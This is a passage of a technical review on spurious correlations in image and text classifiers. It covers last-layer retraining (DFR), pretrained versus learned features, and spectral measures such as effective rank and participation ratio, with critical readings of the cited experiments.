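Group DRO beat ERM by between 2 points (on FMOW) and 47 points (on CelebA) before DFR, but the two were never more than 2 points apart after it, so almost all of group DRO's advantage was in the head. DFR improved the best group DRO networks only on FMOW, which suggests that on the other datasets their heads already weighted the features about as well as a linear head could.

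Long training also seems to affect the head more than the backbone. Without early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.5% on Waterbirds, and DFR raised it to 88.2%.

The last two rows should be read differently. In FMOW, the validation and test images are more recent than the training images, so part of DFR's gain comes from adapting the head to newer images. In CXR-14, the chest drain is a treatment for the disease, and the data contain no healthy patients who have one. Izmailov and colleagues therefore could not balance the groups, so they fitted the new head to all the validation data.

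Hill and colleagues compared retraining the head with training the whole network on more balanced data from the start. They varied the ratio of minority-group size to majority-group size from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and for the data used to retrain the head. A head retrained at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. Across ratios, the two accuracies had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This is good evidence that biased training had done little harm to these backbones, all of which were pretrained.

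Hill and colleagues had first considered another explanation, neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink toward a single point. A collapsed backbone would map training images of waterbirds on land and on water to the same point, but held-out images would still be spread out, so a head fitted to the held-out images might do better. The usual measure of collapse compares the variation within classes with the variation between them, and approaches zero as classes collapse. It did not approach zero on any of the four datasets they tested, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

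They also found that equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, because the best head for that dataset needs more examples from the majority groups. A standard DFR score can therefore understate how well a linear head could do.

### Which backbones score well

A network's original worst-group accuracy is a poor predictor of its DFR score. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation. The original heads' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while the DFR scores ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. The network with the best original head had one of the lower DFR scores, at 89.5%.

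Average accuracy, measured with the groups in their training proportions, is a much better guide to the DFR score. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14, with a wide range of architectures and pretraining. On every dataset except CXR-14, the DFR score rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy before DFR did not, and many Waterbirds networks stayed near 20% whatever their average accuracy.

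Any measure of richness should therefore have to beat average accuracy at predicting how well the core feature can be decoded. Average accuracy requires no group labels if the test data come from the training distribution. But the networks differed in size and pretraining, which could have raised both average accuracy and how well the core feature could be decoded. The linear relationship between them doesn't show that tuning one network for higher average accuracy would improve its core features.

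Pretraining had a large effect. On Waterbirds, the standard ResNet-50 had a DFR score of about 91%. A ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, scored 97.2% after pretraining on ImageNet-22k, which contains photographs in about 22,000 categories, and then on the standard 1,000-category ImageNet. On MultiNLI, the language model DeBERTa-Large scored 84.8%, compared with 73.8% for the older and smaller BERT-Base. Architecture itself seemed to matter less, since convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, followed the same trend.

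Penalties on large weights mostly changed the head. On CelebA, training without a penalty gave the worst original head, about 5 points below the best, but also the highest DFR score. Some other training choices damaged the representation. For example, MixUp, which augments data by blending pairs of training images, lowered the DFR score on the detailed satellite images of FMOW from 42% without augmentation to 30%.

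### Inherited or newly learned

Most of these backbones started from pretrained weights, so a high DFR score may mean that the network learned the core feature despite the correlation, or only that fine-tuning did not erase a feature it already had. One can distinguish these explanations by applying DFR to the pretrained backbone before fine-tuning and to a backbone trained on the biased data from random weights. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR, with image results from Kirichenko and colleagues and text results from Izmailov and colleagues.

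| Dataset and network | Pretraining only | Biased data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 53.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Base | 37.4% | 45.4% | 73.8% |

On Waterbirds, the bird feature comes almost entirely from pretraining. A pretrained backbone scored 88.7% before any training on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning added 4 points. Without pretraining, the score was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn what distinguishes the birds. For a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone, fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised the score only from 94% to 94.3%. That network had already learned to classify many of the bird species in Waterbirds, because they are categories in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature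 learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

CelebA is much better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data. It has about 163,000 training images, and a network trained on them from random weights scored 85.0%, well above the 73.1% from pretraining alone. On MultiNLI, neither pretraining nor training on the dataset was enough by itself. A linear head on BERT's pretrained representation scored close to the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three possible relations, so the representation contained very little that the head could use. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score, but only when the network was already pretrained.

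Kirichenko and colleagues removed the smallest groups from the training set and still got high scores from heads fitted to balanced data. On Waterbirds, the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 89.9%, compared with 90.2% for a network trained on the full set. But ImageNet features alone give 88.7%, so the 89.9% doesn't show that the network learned bird features from data in which the background perfectly predicted the label.

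On CelebA, the score after removing blond men was 89.0%, far above the pretrained baseline, so the network had learned hair colour in training. The remaining data still contained both blond and dark-haired women, whom gender cannot distinguish, so hair colour was still useful to learn even with one group missing. The two removals are therefore not equally severe.

Measuring the effect of the correlation itself requires a comparison with the same network trained without it. For coloured digits, where the networks started from random weights, accuracy was about 3 points lower with a 95% correlation. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds, but both networks started from ImageNet features. The evidence that networks learn core features despite a correlation is therefore strongest for simple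 images and CelebA, and weakest for Waterbirds, the dataset researchers use most.

### When training makes the core feature harder to decode

ERM can also make a core feature less decodable than it was after pretraining. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, attribute this to noise. In their model, the training label depends on a core feature x₁ through y = x₁β + ε_core, and a spurious feature x₂ depends on the label through x₂ = yγ + ε_spu, where β and γ are fixed unit vectors. The core noise ε_core has variance η_core², and the spurious noise ε_spu has variance η_spu² in each coordinate. At test time, x₂ is pure noise with no link to the label.

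The best predictor on the training data uses both features. It gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²),

and gives the rest to the spurious feature. This is like averaging the readings of two instruments and relying more on the less noisy one.

Ye and colleagues then analyse a linear network with a backbone and a head, trained for a long time on unlimited data, and refit the head on test data. If η_core is smaller than η_spu, the error approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. If η_core is larger, the error is at least 1 + m·η_core²/(2η_spu²) times that minimum, where m is between 0 and 1 and depends on the learned weights.

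Suppose η_core = 0.1 and η_spu = 0.3. Then α = 0.9, and the error after retraining is at most 1.11 times the optimum. Swapping the two noise levels gives α = 0.1, and the lower bound can then be as high as 5.5 times the optimum. The backbone now produces mixtures that are mostly spurious. To restore the core feature to full strength, the new head would have to multiply such a mixture by about ten, which would also amplify the noise from the spurious feature.

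The prediction held in an experiment on Dominoes images with an ImageNet-pretrained network. After head retraining, the trained features gave higher accuracy than the pretrained ones when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise, and lower accuracy when it was higher.

By this criterion, Waterbirds is an easy case. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, although some wrong labels mean the core noise is not quite zero. A perfect correlation has no spurious noise, so the condition can't hold, which fits the drop in DFR scores on Dominoes and the coloured digits. Medical data could also violate the condition, because doctors may disagree about a diagnosis while a hospital's metal token is unmistakable.

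Their remedy is to learn some features without labels, freeze them so that a less noisy shortcut can't crowd them out, and train the rest with ERM. When feature noise was large, this improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over the other methods they tried.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Le et al. created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

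| Group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for malignant lesions without a patch, the group on which ERM was least accurate. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because a different group had the lowest accuracy after DFR.

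The results also raise doubts about what DFR repaired. If the original classifier had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant lesion should have caused errors, but accuracy hardly changed. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and this imbalance may explain most of the missed cancers. DFR balances classes as well as groups, so it makes the classifier more likely to predict "malignant", which would raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones. After DFR, accuracy on both classes was higher with a patch than without one. The pasted patches may have looked different from the real ones and given the new head another shortcut.

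Le and colleagues also examined single neurons with heat maps. DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero, but some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear head can sometimes separate such a mixture. If one neuron computes c + s (lesion plus patch) and another computes s, subtracting the second from the first leaves c. This fails if no other neuron carries the patch signal in a suitable form, or if the penalty removes the neuron that does. The heat maps are weaker evidence than the accuracies because, as the researchers acknowledge, they may be inaccurate.

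### Information outside the last layer

DFR uses only the input to the head, and a backbone may discard a useful attribute before that point. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore selected features from every layer. They fitted a linear classifier to all the layers together, with a penalty that favours using few features, then trained a final head on the features with the largest weights.

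| Dataset | DFR on the last layer | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The evidence that attributes were lost is weak. On HAM10000, the gain from using all the layers is about the size of the variation between training runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but the last-layer score of 86.0% is lower than the 88.3% and 89.4% that Kirichenko et al. and Izmailov et al. got from the last layer of the same type of network. Using all the layers may therefore have made up for a poorly fitted head. Most of the selected features also came from late layers.

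Changing the backbone clearly matters for reducing reliance on texture. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Researchers measure this by testing classifiers on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes and counting how often the prediction matches the shape. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues report a rate of 21.4%. Retraining its head on images without texture information increased the rate to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The standard backbone encoded some shape information that its original head underused, but retraining the head produced only about a fifth of the increase achieved by training the whole network.

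## Effective rank and other summaries of the spectrum

Unlike linear probes and DFR, summaries of the spectrum do not need labels for the feature in question, because they describe only how a representation's variation spreads over directions. Researchers can compute them for any network and any set of images, but the calculation does not distinguish variation due to a bird from variation due to the background.

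### Four measures

As before, we centre the matrix of representations for n images by subtracting each neuron's average. The centred matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the variance along the k-th principal direction is λ_k = σ_k²/n.

**Numerical rank** is the number of singular values above a threshold close to zero. It needs a threshold because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. A standard threshold, given in *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times about 10⁻⁷. For 25,600 images and 2,048 neurons, this is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. A direction just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest one.

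**Effective rank** counts weak directions less. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it for signal processing. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p_k, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

The quantity in brackets is the entropy of the shares. If d singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is d. Otherwise it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Del Giudice (2020) describes measures of this kind as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Rotating the representation or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change the effective rank, but rescaling a single neuron generally does.

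Two papers can report different effective ranks for the same network because they apply the formula to different matrices. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances λ_k. RankMe applies it to the matrix of representations, so it uses the square roots of the variances, which are more even and give a higher effective rank.

**Participation ratio** always uses the variances:

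participation ratio = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k².

The participation ratio equals d when d variances are equal and the rest are zero. Because it squares the variances, weak directions count for very little. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), a participation ratio of d typically means that the d strongest directions hold 70–80% of the variance.

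**The power-law exponent** α describes how quickly the variances shrink. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) assumes that λ_k is proportional to k^(−α), so if α = 1, the tenth variance is a tenth of the first. It fits a straight line to ln λ_k against ln k and takes α as the negative of the slope. A high α means the variation is concentrated in few directions, so α usually falls when the other three measures rise.

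### Losing the bird and gaining rank

For the four images in the two-coordinate example, the singular values are 10 and 2, so their shares are 5/6 and 1/6. The entropy is 0.451 and the effective rank is exp(0.451) ≈ 1.57. The participation ratio is 26²/(25² + 1²) ≈ 1.08.

If we delete the bird coordinate and add eight coordinates of independent noise, each with variance 1, the shares become 5/13 for the background and 1/13 for each noise coordinate.

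| Measure | Background and bird | Background and eight noise coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | 2 | 9 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.57 | 7.00 |
| Same formula, from variances | 1.18 | 2.88 |
| Participation ratio | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| Power-law exponent α | 4.64 | 1.11 |
| Accuracy of a bird probe | 100% | 50% |

Every spectral measure indicates more spread in the second representation, although the only useful feature is gone. Its exponent is even close to 1, the value that Agrawal and colleagues associate with good representations. (A spectrum with one large value and eight equal ones isn't a power law, but the fitting procedure still returns a number.)

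The measures can also rise when no information changes. Multiplying the bird coordinate by 5 raises the effective rank from 1.57 to 2, even though a linear probe could recover the bird feature perfectly before and after.

A more general limitation is that spectral measures count directions of variation, which need not correspond to features of the world. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we shuffle a good set of representations among the images, the spectrum stays the same because the cloud of points is unchanged, but a linear classifier can no longer predict the labels.

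### Centring, sample size and noise

The result also depends on which images researchers use and how they process the data. On training images where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, the example's effective rank is 1.31 instead of 1.57, because the two coordinates are correlated.

Skipping centring can raise or lower the effective rank. Suppose the bird coordinate took the values 9 and 11 instead of −1 and +1. The distances between images would be the same, but the effective rank without centring would be 1.89. With values of 99 and 101, it would be 1.21, because the average would dominate. Agrawal and colleagues assume centred data, while the RankMe formula uses the matrix as it is. Chun and colleagues distinguish centring each neuron across images from centring each image across neurons, which generally give different results.

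Small samples lower the measures. After centring, n images can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the 532 balanced images that DFR uses on Waterbirds can't give an effective rank above 531. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. If researchers sample n inputs and m neurons from much larger populations, then on average

1/measured value ≈ 1/n + 1/m + 1/true value.

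The rule assumes centred data, rows and columns of roughly uniform length, and large values of all three quantities. In an artificial network, researchers can usually record every neuron in a layer, so they only need to correct for the number of inputs. A true value of 100 would then be measured as about 50 with 100 inputs, 91 with 1,000 and 99 with 10,000.

The bias arises because the denominator of the participation ratio averages the squared similarity between pairs of inputs. In a small sample, many pairs consist of an input and itself, which inflates the average. The correction by Chun and colleagues leaves these pairs out of both the numerator and the denominator. When they applied it to brain recordings and to a large language model, the corrected estimate did not depend on sample size.

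Estimating effective rank takes large samples too. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images were enough to reach more than 95% of the final value for outputs with 2,048 entries, while the numerical rank converged with fewer images.

Noise raises these measures, a problem that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines in language models. There, the participation ratio can describe the average representation of each token (a word or part of one) over many contexts. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some noise, spread about evenly over all directions. Suppose a representation with 2,048 entries has one real direction of variance 25, and noise adds a variance of 0.05 in every direction. The participation ratio rises from 1 to about 26, although the noise variance in any one direction is only 1/500 of the signal variance.

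This error differs between models because a better language model changes a token's representation more with its context, which leaves more noise in the average. Across the training runs in *Through the Looking Glass*, the variance that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700. A second bias works in the opposite direction, because variances estimated from a finite sample are more uneven than the true ones. This lowers the participation ratio most in the runs where its true value is highest.

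The proposed remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, compute the average representations separately in each half, and measure the covariance between the two sets of averages. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it tends to cancel. Chun and colleagues use a similar correction with two repeated recordings. Without such a correction, a difference in participation ratio between two language models is weak evidence that their representations differ in dimension.

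### Predicting transfer without labels

Garrido and colleagues used effective rank to evaluate self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. Many such methods train an image network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. A network can do this trivially by giving every photograph the same output. In a milder form of this problem, called dimensional collapse, the outputs vary along only a few directions, which may not be apparent from the training loss.

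Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. During training, a small network called a projector processes the backbone's output. They computed the effective rank of the projector's output on 25,600 images. They then discarded the projector and measured how well linear classifiers on the frozen backbone performed on ImageNet and ten other datasets, including satellite images, indoor scenes and car models.

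Within each method, accuracy generally increased with effective rank, but there were exceptions. All the networks did about equally well on the satellite images, and the best VICReg network on the car models did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they warn against using it to compare different methods.

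The paper reports correlations of about 0.99 between effective rank on ImageNet and effective rank on other datasets, and between effective rank and numerical rank. These correlations don't measure the relationship between rank and accuracy.

In a more practical test, Garrido and colleagues chose training settings by effective rank alone. They varied nine settings, such as the learning rate, one at a time and kept the network with the highest rank. Compared with choosing by labelled ImageNet validation images, this lowered average accuracy over the 11 datasets by only 0.4 percentage points, and by 1.2 points for the worst setting. Accuracy on a single dataset could fall further, for example by 4.6 points on car models for one VICReg setting.

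These results are good evidence that effective rank can detect dimensional collapse, but weaker evidence that it can order networks that have not collapsed, because the researchers deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank.

The theory behind RankMe also gives little reason to expect a benefit on tasks like Waterbirds. A linear classifier can't produce outputs of higher rank than its input (apart from a constant), so a task with many classes needs many directions. But according to the paper, the best possible training accuracy stops increasing once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Waterbirds has two classes, and the right single direction is enough to separate them.

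Agrawal and colleagues proposed the power-law exponent α as another label-free measure. In earlier recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys, variances fell roughly as 1/k, or α = 1. Agrawal and colleagues give theoretical reasons to avoid both extremes. If α is large, the weakest directions have so little variance that gradient descent takes very long to fit them, with the time growing as N^α for N training examples. A small α raises the upper bound on a linear model's error on new data.

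They measured α in the layers of nine ImageNet-pretrained networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families. They also tested ResNet-50 networks trained with three self-supervised methods and one trained with labels. For each layer, they compared α with the accuracy of a linear classifier on STL10 (object photographs) and MIT67 (indoor scenes). Accuracy was highest when α was close to 1.

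On STL10, Agrawal and colleagues report a correlation of −0.922 between α and accuracy for layers with α above 1, and the same value for layers with α below 1. The second figure should presumably be positive, since accuracy that peaks at α = 1 must rise as α approaches 1 from below. Depth may also account for much of the correlation, because deeper layers both had α closer to 1 and produced better features for recognizing objects. Comparing finished networks instead of layers avoids this problem. They did this for networks trained with the self-supervised method Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and STL10, and α was again correlated with accuracy across training settings.

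Garrido and colleagues could not reproduce the pattern in their own networks. Accuracy did not improve as α approached 1, and when they measured α on the projector's output, lower values tended to be better. The spectra of collapsed networks had a plateau followed by a sharp drop, which a power law fits poorly. Choosing settings by α lowered average accuracy by about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for effective rank.

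Both papers describe some of their tests as out-of-distribution, but these use new classes and a newly trained linear classifier. Neither paper tests what happens when a correlation that the classifier has learned to rely on stops holding.

### CLIP and masked autoencoders

Garrido and colleagues warned against comparing effective rank between training methods, and such comparisons show why. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, while CLIP learns to match images with captions. In *Vision Learners Meet Web Image-Text Pairs*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained both on the same three web datasets, CC3M (about 3 million image-caption pairs), W200M (200 million) and LAION400M (400 million), and computed effective rank on ImageNet images.

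| Measurement | Pretraining data | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | W200M | 674 | 312 |
| Effective rank | LAION400M | 689 | 425 |
| Linear classifier, ImageNet accuracy | CC3M | 57.4% | 55.1% |
| Linear classifier, average accuracy on six other datasets | CC3M | 60.1% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned network, ImageNet accuracy | W200M | 83.3% | 79.8% |

CLIP has a lower effective rank than MAE in this comparison, but linear classifiers were 4.7 to 8.4 percentage points more accurate on CLIP's representation for all six datasets other than ImageNet. On ImageNet, MAE did slightly better with a linear classifier and clearly better when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. Which network looks better therefore depends on whether the backbone is frozen.

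The difference in rank is plausible because filling in missing pixels requires details of texture and brightness that captions rarely mention. These details add directions of variation whether or not a later task needs them.

The exact ranks deserve some caution. Zhao and colleagues report an effective rank of 792 for their own method, but they say that their experiments on the larger datasets mainly use ViT-B, a vision transformer whose representation has 768 entries. Effective rank can't exceed the number of entries, so 792 must either come from a wider representation or be an error. The table also combines ranks and linear-classifier results from networks pretrained on different data.

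### Rich training with few features

In learning theory, "rich" has nearly the opposite meaning. In lazy training, the backbone's features hardly change from their random starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model that uses them. In rich training, the features change substantially and tend to concentrate in the few directions that the output requires. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) call training richest when the network learns the minimum number of features needed to express its output.

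Their measure compares the representation with the network's own output:

D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP).

T describes how similarly the representation treats each pair of inputs, and T_MP describes the same for an ideal representation that contains only the output's directions, all equally strong. CKA scores the match between them from 0 to 1, so D_LR = 0 is the richest possible result. For a finite set of inputs, let A be the matrix of dot products between their centred representations and B the same matrix for their centred outputs. Then CKA = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²).

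Nam and colleagues prove that neural collapse is a special case. If a network classifies its training data perfectly, the classes are balanced and D_LR is 0, then all examples of a class have the same representation, apart from differences that don't overlap with the directions separating the classes. The averages of the C classes are equally far apart and span C − 1 directions with equal variance.

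The experiments came close to this limit. Nam and colleagues applied the entropy formula to variances and counted the overall average as one extra dimension. By this measure, a ResNet-18 had an effective dimension of 10.4 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 99.9 after training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. In networks like these, a spectral measure mostly reflects the number of classes. A low value that would signal failure in self-supervised learning can be a normal result of successful training with labels. Hill and colleagues showed, though, that collapse is not inevitable.

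Rich training often accompanies high accuracy, but the two can come apart.

| Data and training | D_LR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 with batch normalization | 0.073 | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 without batch normalization | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0.031 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, randomly shuffled labels | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| Digits with a label code, all layers trained | 0.009 | 10.0% |
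| Digits with a label code, only the head trained | 0.63 | 74.4% |

Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made VGG-16 richer and far more accurate. Without it, the variance was spread over many more directions, so a wider spectrum went with worse performance. Training on shuffled labels was just as rich, although there was nothing useful to learn.

The last two rows test a spurious correlation. Nam and colleagues used ten pixels in each image of a handwritten digit to encode a label, which was correct in training and random in testing. A network given the usual rich training concentrated on the code and did no better than guessing on the test images, because it could not fall back on the digit's shape. When they trained only the head, on top of random features, the classifier used the whole image and got 74.4% right.

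The two-coordinate example gives a similar result. Unlike the spectral measures, D_LR depends on the head. D_LR is 0.04, close to the richest possible value, for head A (c + s), which misclassifies every image in two groups. It is 0.57 for head B (6c + s), which classifies every image correctly.

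## Rank and reliance on spurious features

Spectral measures can't identify features, but they could be used to detect reliance on a shortcut if training on a spurious correlation reliably narrowed the spectrum. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) were the first to report such a link, in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*. They found that spurious correlations lower a representation's effective rank, and that lowering the rank further makes a network rely more on the spurious feature.

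The two-coordinate example shows that low rank isn't always harmful, because its effect on robustness depends on which directions a network loses. Deleting either coordinate reduces the effective rank to 1. Without the bird coordinate, no head can recognize the birds, but without the background coordinate, any head with a positive weight on the bird coordinate gets all four groups right.

### Effective rank as the correlation grows

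Park and colleagues used two datasets with ten classes each. In one, handwritten digits appear on coloured backgrounds, and each digit usually has its own colour. In the other, Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph usually has its own type of image corruption. An image is bias-aligned if its spurious feature is the usual one for its class, and bias-conflicting otherwise.

The effective rank of the last layer before the head fell as the share of aligned training images rose. This happened with a small convolutional network on the digits, a ResNet-18 on the photographs and a vision transformer on both. On the digits, the few strongest directions kept about the same relative size, while most of the others shrank.

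| Aligned share of training images | Digits: accuracy without the correlation | Digits: scaled nuclear norm | Photographs: accuracy without the correlation | Photographs: scaled nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no correlation) | 99.9% | 2.47 | 78.7% | 7.12 |
| 95% | 88.3% | 2.56 | 46.2% | 5.92 |
| 98% | 68.1% | 2.56 | 34.2% | 6.34 |
| 99% | 36.2% | 2.59 | 26.8% | 6.54 |
| 99.5% | 13.6% | 2.46 | 20.9% | 6.51 |

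The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, divided here by the number of neurons. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for rank because it is easier to optimize, but in this experiment it does not fall steadily. It grows with the overall size of the activations, while effective rank does not, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that the link depends on the choice of spectral measure.

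The researchers controlled the share of aligned images in the training data, so the drops in effective rank and accuracy are both effects of that data. The experiment doesn't show that either drop caused the other. The measured rank also depends on the images used to measure it, so a fair comparison needs the same balanced images for every network.

Lower rank also didn't mean that the digit was missing from the representation. Park and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild the input image from the frozen representation. For a network trained on 95% aligned images, the decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour well, even in conflicting images. This fits the high DFR score that Kirichenko and colleagues got for coloured digits at the same level of correlation.

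### Making neurons copy one another

To lower the rank deliberately, Park and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. If C_ij is the correlation between neurons i and j over a batch of images, the penalty is

−Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²,

multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. It is lowest when every pair of neurons has a correlation of +1 or −1. All the neurons then carry the same signal, apart from sign and scale, and the effective rank is 1.

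This penalty doesn't by itself favour spurious features. In the biased training data of the two-coordinate example, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty is −2 × 0.81 = −1.62. Two copies of the background coordinate would lower it to −2, and so would two copies of the bird coordinate. Which feature survives must therefore depend on the rest of the training process, including which is easier to learn.

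The spurious feature remained in the experiments. The next table compares training with and without the penalty. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two collections. One collection contains 90% of the pneumonia cases, and the other contains 90% of the healthy cases.

| Data | Aligned images, no penalty | Aligned images, penalty | Conflicting images, no penalty | Conflicting images, penalty |
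|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 60% aligned | 99.5% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 38.2% |
| Chest X-rays, 90% aligned | 95.2% | 96.6% | 29.8% | 17.1% |

The digit results are the clearer evidence because the correlation was weak enough that ordinarily trained models classified conflicting images almost perfectly. The X-ray test set has only 250 images, and the 13-point drop corresponds to about 16 images.

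With the penalty, the decoder also produced blurred digits, and some turned into the digit usually paired with the background colour. The penalty removed information about shape that was preserved under the correlation alone.

When the data had two spurious features, the penalty increased reliance on both. In one set of digit images, the colour on the left of the background matched the digit in 99% of training images, and the colour on the right matched it in 95%. The penalty reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 41.6% on images where only the left colour matched, and from 29.3% to 8.7% on images where only the right colour matched.

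These interventions change the correlations between neurons, not rank alone. The penalty also competes with the classification loss, so some of the damage could come from generally worse training. A useful control would lower the rank by the same amount while preserving the directions that encode the digit.

Raising the rank has not been shown to have the opposite effect. Park and colleagues report, without giving figures, that decorrelating the neurons during self-supervised training did not produce an unbiased representation. They also varied the temperature, which controls how strongly contrastive training separates similar images. Higher temperatures lowered both effective rank and accuracy on conflicting faces, but very low temperatures can also hurt performance. Strong penalties on large weights lowered both on one face dataset but not on CelebA.

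In another experiment, they changed a classifier's reliance on colour without changing the representation. They trained a backbone on randomly coloured digits without using labels, froze it and fitted two heads. The head fitted to balanced data got 96.1% of conflicting images right, while the head fitted to 99.5% aligned data got 70.0%. Both heads used the same backbone, so its effective rank on any given set of images was the same.

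Park and colleagues used the low-rank network only to find conflicting images. They then fitted a head to an ordinary backbone, giving extra weight to the training images the low-rank network had misclassified. When they predicted gender from faces with age as the spurious feature, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 36.4% to 59.5%. Upweighting the ordinary network's own mistakes instead raised it to 53.0%, so the low-rank network accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

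### Restricting a correction to a few directions

Restricting the number of directions can also improve robustness. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start with an ERM-trained network, freeze it and add a correction to the head's output. They compute the correction as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data and find the probability p that the network gives to the correct label of each example.
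2. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where γ controls how strongly mistakes count.
3. Compute the weighted covariance matrix of the representations and keep its k strongest directions.
4. Fit a linear correction that can use only those k directions.

In the two-coordinate example, head A, c + s, misclassifies the points (1, −5) and (−1, 5). If all the weight falls on these errors, their covariance has rank one, and a point's position along its single direction is proportional to c − 5s. Adding 0.2 × (c − 5s) to the head's output gives 1.2c, which classifies every image correctly.

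The method needs no group labels. Without using any to choose settings either, Gourabathina and colleagues compared it with retraining the entire head:

| Dataset | Original network | Entire head retrained | Correction in k directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 56.4% | 75.3% |

The scores are worst-group accuracies. The restricted correction also did better on the other three datasets in this comparison.

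"Rank-constrained" is a slightly misleading name for the correction that helped. A head for two classes has only two rows of weights, so no correction to it can have a rank above 2. For Waterbirds, the researchers tried k = 4, 16 and 32, which limited the directions the correction could use but not its rank. The representation kept all its directions.

The benefit may largely come from less overfitting. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images, of which about 48 would have a mismatched background. Retraining the entire head means fitting 4,096 weights, compared with at most 64 for the correction.

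The choice of directions matters too, as Gourabathina and colleagues found in synthetic data where each of K minority groups needed a different direction. Their correction restored worst-group accuracy only when k reached K. When they used the directions of highest ordinary variance instead, no value of k helped. A correction also can't restore a feature that the backbone doesn't encode.

### Large learning rates and compressible networks

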